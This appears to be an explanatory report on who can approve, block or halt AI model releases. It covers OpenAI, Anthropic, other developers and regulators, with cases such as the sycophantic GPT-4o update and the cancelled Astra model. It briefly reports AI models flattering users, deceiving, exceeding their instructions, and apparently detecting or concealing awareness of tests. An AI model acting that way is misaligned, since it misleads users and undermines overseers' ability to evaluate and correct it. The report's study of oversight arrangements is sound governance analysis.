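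In the responsibility matrix's terms, OpenAI described three people as responsible and one as accountable. This arrangement is sound if Jain has the time and evidence to judge the risks together. It would be weaker if she reported to an executive who was also accountable for the pace of research, because the second line would then be part of the first.

Neither account changes who formally decides. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The Preparedness team supplied much of the evidence, so its fate mainly affects what information reaches those people. The process was evidently still running on the day of the denial, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which applied the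 framework's thresholds to Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the highest cyber level. So the new arrangement could still produce an unwelcome finding. But Astra's results were hard to miss, and a central team would be most useful when the signs are faint and spread across several subjects.

### Independence in a small team

A four-person insurance broker with its own AI assistant can't staff three lines, but it can still keep any one person from doing every job on the same release. One person changes the prompt, a second who hasn't seen the change scores old and new replies in shuffled order, and a third, who normally handles complaints, decides whether to release it. The roles rotate the next month, so everyone learns what it's like to have their work refused.

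The broker could also pay an outside claims specialist to read 40 conversations a month. At six minutes per conversation and $80 an hour, that costs $320 a month. Two small firms could review each other's assistants for free, if they don't compete and customers' details stay private.

These arrangements are better at catching flaws that builders overlook in their own work than at countering the builders' interests. All four people at the broker want the business to survive, and the person who decides has lunch with the person who built the system. A threshold fixed in advance is therefore more useful in a small firm than in a large one, since a colleague can point to the number instead of criticising a friend. If the complaints handler objects and the others go ahead, they should record the objection and the date.

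### What official documents ask of deploying organisations

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary, so the insurer could legally ignore it. It recommends that organisations document who is responsible for managing AI risks and make executives answerable for decisions about them. Regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. The framework also recommends assigning people to override or deactivate a system that performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use. It doesn't specify how independent an internal expert must be, so a close colleague of the developers could qualify.

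US federal agencies have firmer instructions. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment under conditions that reflect its real use, and assess its likely impact. If they can't see inside a supplier's product, they must still test it, for example by sending it queries and examining the answers, as the insurer does with its model. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. An agency that can't comply must safely stop using the system or obtain a waiver.

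The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific system, but must find in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency tracks its waivers and reports them to the budget office. This process is more demanding than an informal exception, but the memorandum also makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting the use of AI. The official who decides whether a system can skip a test may therefore also want it adopted.

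The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers of high-risk systems, including those used for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance. These would include an assistant that helped set life-insurance premiums, but probably not one that only explains motor policies. A deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It doesn't need the provider's consent to suspend use.

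The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as insurance pricing. An insurer with customers in the EU should confirm the current date with its lawyers. Waiting until then to name someone who can switch a system off would be unwise, since the insurer needs such a person whether or not the law requires one.

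### Outside reviewers

An outside reviewer doesn't depend on the product head for promotion, but may depend on the company for access, permission to publish and the next contract. Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations evaluate early versions of its models with their own methods, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) is unusually specific about the terms of such evaluations, because three companies answered detailed questions about the testing of their most capable public models.

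| | OpenAI (o3) | Zhipu AI (GLM-4 Plus) | xAI (Grok 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before public release | Yes, by METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and two government institutes | Yes, by unnamed organisations | No |
| Deepest access | Versions without safety training or filters | Safety filters switched off | Not applicable |
| Longest continuous access | More than two weeks | More than three weeks | Not applicable |
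| Limits on the number of queries | Higher than for customers, but capped | None | Not applicable |
| Tests finished before broad use by staff | No | Some of them | Not applicable |

Zhipu's answers deserve caution. It ticked "yes" for outside testing but explained that it "intended" to share its model with independent organisations, which suggests that some of the testing had not happened yet.

OpenAI's outside testers finished testing o3 before the public could use it but after many of the company's own teams could. Their findings could therefore influence the public release but not the decision to let staff use the model. OpenAI gave the same answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), from that winter's survey, and again in the 2026 survey. By then it had also told the institute that internal use of a model with high cyber capability is a risk in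 its own right, and that it was speeding up work on evaluations and safeguards for it.

OpenAI also controlled much of what the public could learn. Testers needed its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and it had the final say on what appeared in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. It paid some testers, but the payment did not depend on their results.

These are all the companies' own answers. Four of the seven companies in the 2025 index, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, didn't respond. In 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), five of nine responded. In its 2026 answers, Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the tested version and the released one, and that its public summary hadn't mentioned them. The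 changes may well have been harmless, but a tester who had examined the earlier version couldn't have known that, so reviewers should check which version they are judging.

Testing only the finished model also doesn't show how its behavior changed during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which signs that the model suspected a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A model may also learn to hide such reasoning, and a tester who sees only the final version can then miss a tendency that was obvious halfway through.

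The invented insurer could put most of the remedies into an ordinary contract. An outside reviewer would receive the exact version due for release, the test questions and the raw replies. The reviewer's report would go to the chief risk officer as well as the product head, at least five working days before the decision. The fee would be the same whatever the report concluded. If the insurer later quoted the review in its advertising, the reviewer could publish the parts the insurer had left out.

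### Reviewers inside the company

In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. METR carried out the first at a frontier developer, spending three weeks at Anthropic. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the second at OpenAI in July and August 2026 to investigate the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident.

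That investigation shows how much the terms matter. OpenAI had planned for two days on site and agreed to extend the work to six. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. But the investigators could ask how the company had assembled its data, and they obtained a fuller set of transcripts after finding gaps in the first. Testers who only query a model from outside would have found it harder to notice those gaps.

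The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments, with ongoing access in Anthropic's case. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay continuously and see what the company's own risk assessors see. The company would have to explain why it refused any access. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluators would state whether any removal affected their conclusions.

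The case for keeping evaluators on site continuously is that internal systems change quickly, and that a company that chooses when to invite reviewers may do so when it expects good news. Unannounced visits would also make it harder for a company to choose the timing, but vetting visitors and arranging secure access takes time. Evaluators who are always on site may become too friendly with their hosts. The paper suggests having colleagues who work off site review the findings, and making evaluators wait before they take a job with a company they assessed. US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year.

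Developers have reasons to hesitate over outside assessments. Assessors may overhear commercial secrets, and a written report can end up in court, as when a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by refusing to be assessed. Some outside review is becoming compulsory. For example, Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. An annual audit can catch a company that ignores its own procedures, but it won't necessarily come before any particular release.

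Charnock and colleagues consider four ways of handling serious findings: having no formal procedure, reporting to a senior employee responsible for safety, escalating to the board or another oversight body, and escalating to a government body. They recommend the second and third now, and the fourth as the practice matures. Each successive option reaches someone with more power to act, but none lets the evaluators stop a deployment themselves.

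Some of the older industries the paper takes as models go further. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and the main federal bank regulator keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks. In American meat production, nobody may slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present, so a plant that loses its inspector has to stop. Under a voluntary agreement, an AI developer could keep working even if its embedded evaluators left in protest.

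## Who holds the power to block a release

In the invented insurer's responsibility matrix, the chief risk officer is only "consulted" on the release decision. Suppose a new version of the assistant meets its thresholds, but the officer has read twenty of its replies about flood cover and thinks they will mislead customers. The product head wants to release it tomorrow. What happens next depends on which of four powers the officer has, though people often call all four a "veto".

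If the officer can only *recommend* against the release, the product head has to hear the objection but may ignore it. If the officer can *withhold approval*, the release can't go ahead until the officer signs. If the officer can *order a halt*, the release needs no signature from the officer, who can still step in and stop it. Someone who can *remove the decision-maker* may have no say over this release, but can replace the product head with a person who would decide differently.

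| Power | If its holder does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | The decision owner decides alone | The decision owner can ignore it |
| Withhold approval | The release waits | A slow or timid holder delays good releases |
| Order a halt | The release goes ahead | The holder has to find out in time |
| Remove the decision-maker | The release goes ahead | It takes time, and the successor may agree with the predecessor |

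Blocking authority can be the power to withhold a required approval or the power to order a halt. If a committee is too busy to meet, no release that needs its approval can go ahead, but a committee that can only order a halt won't stop any releases.

### OpenAI's advisers and chief executive

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence before any release that the company's Preparedness Framework covers. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend changes. Under Appendix B of the framework, "the CEO or a person designated by them" makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" and so cannot block a release by delay.

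The chief executive or a designate also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes the final decision when the group can't agree. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The stated aim is to mix fresh views with continuity, but a member who objects often may worry about not being reappointed.

The framework does contain firm rules. For example, OpenAI may not deploy a model with High capability, the level below Critical, without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, so this rule blocks a release only if leadership judges that they aren't. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that relaxing the requirements wouldn't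 meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

The framework dates from April 2025 and may not last much longer. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's November account of its safeguards still described the same bodies. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them.

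The team that built a model must get the advisers' approval to release it, but the chief executive can overrule the advisers under Appendix B, so they can't stop a release. If staff disagree about whether to publish a safety incident, the advisers have the final say.

Anyone who orders a halt also needs a way to carry it out. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has built a central system called Control Room that stops the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room itself fails, frontier models in research stop producing output. The default is therefore to stop after a technical failure, but to proceed if a board committee is silent.

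### OpenAI's commitments to Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She agreed not to object to the reorganisation in return for the commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

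The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can demand extra safeguards and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee can therefore stop a model that passes every test but still worries the people responsible for it. This power goes further than Appendix B, written six months earlier, under which the committee reviews decisions and the full board "may reverse a decision". But OpenAI doesn't need the committee's approval to release a model, so a release goes ahead unless the committee acts.

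The committee therefore depends on hearing about problems early. The commitments help by letting its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attend every meeting of the company's board and the board's committees. He also receives the information given to the company's directors. But board papers are a slow way to learn about a model that staff may have been using for weeks, and the people who prepare them work for the executives whose decisions the committee reviews.

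The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also dismiss them. When those directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission and must disregard stockholders' financial interests. Overlap between the two boards weakens the nonprofit's power to dismiss, because anyone who sits on both would have to decide whether to remove themselves. The commitments require only two of the nonprofit's directors, one of them the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to arrange this.

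Removal can also fail for reasons no document covers. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

The Delaware Department of Justice lists no duty for the committee to announce that it has considered a halt, so outsiders can't easily distinguish a committee whose private objections succeed from one that never objects. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance, which makes it harder to weaken the committee without her knowledge.

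### Anthropic's two officers, board and trust

Anthropic gives the decision to two people, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's experts first draft a Risk Report, and colleagues criticise it. The two then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any deployment or development plans that depend on it. This is the process in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026 and was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic's policy page.

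The officer's duties under Anthropic's policy also include approving relevant deployment decisions. This seems to mean that a release needs the agreement of both the chief executive and the officer, which would give the officer a power to block that OpenAI's advisers lack. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree or who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can, an officer who refuses to approve a release risks being fired.

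The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, usually learn of the decision after the two officers have approved the Risk Report. However, the board and the Trust must each explicitly approve the report if a *marginal risk* argument plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, which gives both a veto. In such an argument, Anthropic would concede that AI poses a high risk across the industry but claim that its own models add little because competitors' models would pose similar risks anyway.

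This provision applies where an independent check is most useful, since "others would do it anyway" can be used to excuse almost anything. But it has gaps. The board and the Trust approve a report that comes out every three to six months, and Anthropic can release models in between. The policy also doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. If the two officers do, they control whether the veto applies to them.

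When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it planned for the Trust to elect a majority of the company's directors. Because directors can replace a chief executive, this would give the Trust indirect power to remove one. The design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That provision matters more now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public.

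| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and outside reviewers |
| Withhold approval | Only the chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust if marginal risk is central |
| Order a halt | Board committee | No separate provision in the policy |
| Remove the decision-maker | Nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors | Trust elects directors |

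Outside reviewers can't block a release at Anthropic, although the Trust can demand a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The officers may have acted on the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may later require this. When METR reviewed the August report, it could publish its disagreements with Anthropic and disclose whether the company had redacted anything, but it had no say over what Anthropic did next.

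Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has announced that, as a company, it has met this threshold. Zinner points out that the documentation for its newest model, dated the day before the announcement, says that the model itself hasn't met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the announcement relied on expectations about future models. But the review rule applies to individual models, so the company could cross the threshold without any released model requiring an outside review.

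### What changed from version 2

Anthropic summed up version 2.2 of its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3, from February 2026, drops that unconditional promise. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

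Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful developer sets the pace, and the one that paused loses influence over safety research and policy. The company admits that this "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

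Neither promise applies between those two situations, in a close race where at least one competitor is careless or secretive. A company would also feel the most pressure to release in such a race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two promises don't cover, but nobody can enforce that commitment.

Under version 2, the two officers informed the board and the Trust of a decision to deploy before going ahead. Under version 3.4, they share their decision "promptly" after approving the Risk Report. In exchange, version 3 gives the board and the Trust their veto over marginal-risk arguments, and an April 2026 update gave the Trust its powers over outside review. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member.

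In announcing the new version, Anthropic said it would increase the "transparency and accountability of our decision-making". Its defenders can reasonably add that the old promise might have proved impossible to keep, and that admitting this early does less harm than rewriting the rule just before a release. Critics answer that a promise to stop is useful because it holds even when stopping would hurt the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with "a unique governance structure" and a safety culture that he considers relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks Anthropic may do well if its approach can solve the dangers that arise, but that things look grim for everyone if the dangers go well beyond that.

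Version 3 is weaker than version 2 at blocking a release. Under version 2, a model without adequate safeguards was supposed to stay unreleased even if nobody objected, but now a person usually has to decide to stop it. Version 3 is probably a better source of information about risks, because the company has to explain regularly why it thinks the benefits justify them.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, those with the power to change the policy can get around it by rewriting it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, so the Trust can advise on changes but doesn't vote on them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation to leadership, which decides.

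### Five other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies and lists accountability and conditions for halting deployment and development among the recurring features. The halting conditions don't always establish who can stop a release if the chief executive disagrees.

The table covers frameworks that five developers published in 2025: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February), Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August). Companies revise these documents often, so the job titles in particular may have changed.

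| Developer | Who approves a release | Condition that stops it | Where the text is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | The body doesn't find the safety case adequate for a model that has reached a critical capability level | Who could overrule that body |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | A risk that the company can't sufficiently mitigate | What the board can do if it disagrees with them |
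| Meta | A leadership team | Risk at the "high" level for release, or the "critical" level for further development | Any approval from outside management |
| Amazon | Senior leadership, in a go/no-go review | Capability above a critical threshold without adequate safeguards | What happens if the executives disagree |
| xAI | Nobody named, though the company intends to give each risk an owner | Results on set benchmarks, such as how often a model lies | Who approves a release, and who can refuse one |

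Google DeepMind and Microsoft both require approval before a model is released, but the approvers work for the company that wants to release it. A corporate council can still be fairly independent of the team that built the model, much as the insurer's risk department is independent of its product team, but the council is much less independent of the chief executive.

xAI relies more on numbers, which has the advantage that outsiders could check whether the company kept to its rule. But a benchmark can't refuse a release. Somebody has to run it, accept the result and withdraw the model from the launch plan, and a framework that names no such person leaves the job to whoever happens to be in charge.

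None of the five frameworks explains how to remove the person who decides, a matter usually left to a company's bylaws. A reader therefore can't judge the strength of a veto from the safety framework alone. If the chief executive can replace a committee's members at will, the committee is only advisory, whatever the framework calls it. NVIDIA's requirement that an independent committee approve the risk assessment for its most dangerous class of models is stronger as written, but its strength also depends on who can replace the committee's members.

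### What governments can do

In the United States, the federal government's tests of frontier models before release grew out of voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024 with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. The agreements gave the center access to major new models before and after their release but no power to block a release, so its findings are advisory.

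Some developers say they want more than this. OpenAI is asking Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", and says it will support state laws until Congress acts. The California bills it supports include SB 813, on independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. In December 2026, Microsoft called for mandatory government testing.

Mandatory testing would give the government a veto only if the law made release conditional on passing. A weaker law could require a developer to hand over a model and wait for the results, but let it release the model regardless of the results. It could also require the developer to respond to the results in writing. A law that did include a veto would have to specify what counts as passing, which even developers find hard to do, as the evidence on dangerous capabilities showed.

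The AI Kill Switch Act is still a proposal, so no federal official can use it to stop a model. If such a law only allowed officials to shut down public services, it would not cover a model that only the developer's staff use. A halt that required weeks of hearings would come too late for a model that is already attacking other people's computers. But letting an official order a halt alone, without court review, would invite political abuse.

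California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and release a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Developers don't need state approval to release a model, but a large developer that violates its own published framework is subject to civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

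That gives some legal force to companies' promises about releases, but only to those in the document that counts under California law. For OpenAI, that document is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the company says it won't deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate, partly for practices that go beyond legal requirements, and the governance framework refers to Appendix B only for additional detail. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks", outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that broke one of its more ambitious voluntary promises might therefore not have broken the law. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

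The European Union has the strongest powers of the three. Developers don't need permission to put a general-purpose model on the EU market, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on such models. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself. It can also ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

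This is a power to halt, but like other such powers, it works only if the Commission finds out in time. The EU's code of practice helps because developers that sign it agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary exercises "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes, but OpenAI's framework doesn't specify whether that board can refuse a release that OpenAI's chief executive has approved.

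### An independent veto or executive responsibility

The main argument for an independent veto is that the person who decides has too much to gain from a release. A chief executive who delays a model loses revenue and perhaps staff within weeks, but if a released model turns out to be dangerous, much of the damage falls on people outside the company. Fixed thresholds don't remove this conflict of interest, because executives still interpret ambiguous results.

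Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The dispute is over whether they should be required to. An executive who is willing to hold a model back doesn't need someone else to have a veto, but nobody can know in advance which executives will still be willing when a competitor is two weeks ahead.

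Those who prefer executive responsibility argue that the chief executive can weigh the dangers of releasing a model against the dangers of withholding it, such as leaving a security flaw unrepaired in the old version. Executives have the technical staff and can act within an hour, whereas an outside committee meets a few times a year and sees what management shows it. Supporters also argue that shared authority can weaken everyone's sense of duty, because the executive can blame the committee for approving a release and the committee can reply that it relied on the executive's evidence.

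Veto-holders may also refuse too often, as the insurer's chief risk officer might if every release needed the officer's approval. Anthropic's argument about competition also applies here, because a veto at one company may let a competitor without one take the lead. That is a good reason for governments to apply the same rule to all developers, but a weaker reason for one company to have no check at all. The case for having no check assumes that the model would have been safer in the company's hands than in a competitor's, an assumption that an independent body could examine.

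Requiring a second approval can stop more unsafe releases, but it can also block more safe ones. Suppose an executive and an independent body each approve 20% of unsafe releases by mistake and refuse 5% of safe ones. If their mistakes are unrelated and both must approve, they let through only 4% of unsafe releases (0.2 × 0.2) but block 9.75% of safe ones (1 − 0.95²).

If one release in 50 is unsafe, then out of 1,000 releases the second approval stops about three more unsafe ones and blocks about 47 more safe ones. Blocking about 15 safe releases to stop each unsafe one would be unreasonable if the unsafe models were merely curt, but well worth it if they could help someone cause an epidemic.

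The gain disappears if the two make the same mistakes. A body that reads only the executive's summary will tend to be wrong whenever the summary is, and then nearly 20% of unsafe releases still get through. Direct access to test results and to the people who ran the tests is therefore at least as useful as a formal veto. This is a reason to give the veto-holder the outside evaluators' findings before the decision.

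On balance, a chief executive should make most release decisions, and an independent body should have to approve the few that could cause severe and irreversible harm. Giving the body only a power to halt those releases is too weak, because a dangerous model gets through whenever the body is late or badly informed. The body should have a deadline, so that it can't block a model by not meeting, and should have to give reasons for its decisions. The chief executive shouldn't be able to appoint or dismiss its members. None of the developers discussed here has published an arrangement that clearly meets all these conditions, though OpenAI's committee is close to independent and Anthropic's rule on marginal risk comes close to requiring approval.

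The hypothetical insurer can apply the same reasoning on a smaller scale by adding a column for blocking authority to its matrix. The product head still decides on releases, but needs the chief risk officer's signature whenever a reviewer suspects that the new version reveals personal data or makes false statements about cover, deadlines or amounts. On everything else, including tone and speed, the officer can only advise. The officer has two working days to sign or refuse in writing, after which a deputy has one more. If neither answers, the release stays on hold. Only the board can dismiss the officer.

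Tomorrow's release will not go ahead because the officer believes the replies about flood cover are misleading. A claims specialist now has to check all twenty against the policy. If the officer had merely found them too chatty, the product head could have released the new version as planned despite the comment.

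## Overrides, halts and restarts in practice

At the hypothetical insurer, the new version stays on hold because the chief risk officer won't sign. The hold works only if everyone follows the sign-off rule. An engineer could still switch the version on for a few customers and call it a trial, or the product head could find a reason why this release doesn't need a signature.

Several disputes at frontier developers show how such arrangements work under pressure. The public cases are mostly failures, because a company that delays a release for two weeks rarely announces it. These cases can therefore show how an arrangement fails, but not how often that happens.

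### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company wanted the model's personality to feel more intuitive, according to its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Instead, the model became *sycophantic*, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's longer account from May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, lists worse effects, including validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

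Before the release, OpenAI ran fixed tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

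The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But the release process included no test for sycophancy.

The good results were also less independent than they looked, because OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the user trial used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would naturally do well on that measure. OpenAI believes that training on these ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

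OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good scores because a few experts felt uneasy about it. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI attributes the decision to "we" and names no decision owner.

By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The product had 500 million weekly users, and about five days passed between first release and full withdrawal.

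The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the people who had talked to the model. The criticism is fair, but the mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine.

### Blocking a launch on qualitative evidence

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems would count as reasons to block a launch. Previously, the company had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop launches. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measures or qualitative evidence, even when user trials looked good.

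It added tests for sycophancy to the release process and planned an early-access phase for some updates so that volunteers could comment before launch. It also promised to announce even small updates. It hadn't announced the April one in advance because it had expected the change to be subtle.

These rules don't specify how much unease is enough to block a launch. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to seven faulty ones and 18 sound ones. Refusing all 25 would needlessly block 18 sound updates, but ignoring the objections would let seven faulty ones through.

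A better response is to hold the release briefly and turn the objection into a test. If a tester thinks the model agrees too readily, someone can write 50 questions in which the user is plainly mistaken and compare the old version's replies with the new one's. This might take a day or two. If the test shows no problem but the tester still objects, the decision owner should have to answer the objection in writing.

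OpenAI later cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. It confirmed the decision on September 28, 2026, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. The model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

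In 2025 OpenAI promised to treat deception, among other faults, as grounds for blocking a release, so the decision fits the newer rule. That is weak evidence that the rule caused the decision, because OpenAI was also under close public scrutiny and had paused training on its most capable models that month after a security incident. Releasing a model with poor alignment scores would have been hard to defend under any rule.

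Jackson said OpenAI had made a good decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one making it. Outside scientists expressed similar views in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision and called for independent oversight, partly so that others could learn how such decisions are made. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had stopped the release but couldn't judge whether its threshold was right.

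### The early GPT-4 test in India

The GPT-4o update went through OpenAI's whole process, but an older dispute concerns a test that went ahead before the required review. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release. In June 2024, the New York Times published an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He had heard that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing with an unreleased GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. He also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout once it learned of the tests.

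Microsoft first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the newspaper that the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After publication, the company acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The joint board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand, though Microsoft said the board approved them later. OpenAI replied more generally that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems.

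The journalist Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 how OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval. An employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it.

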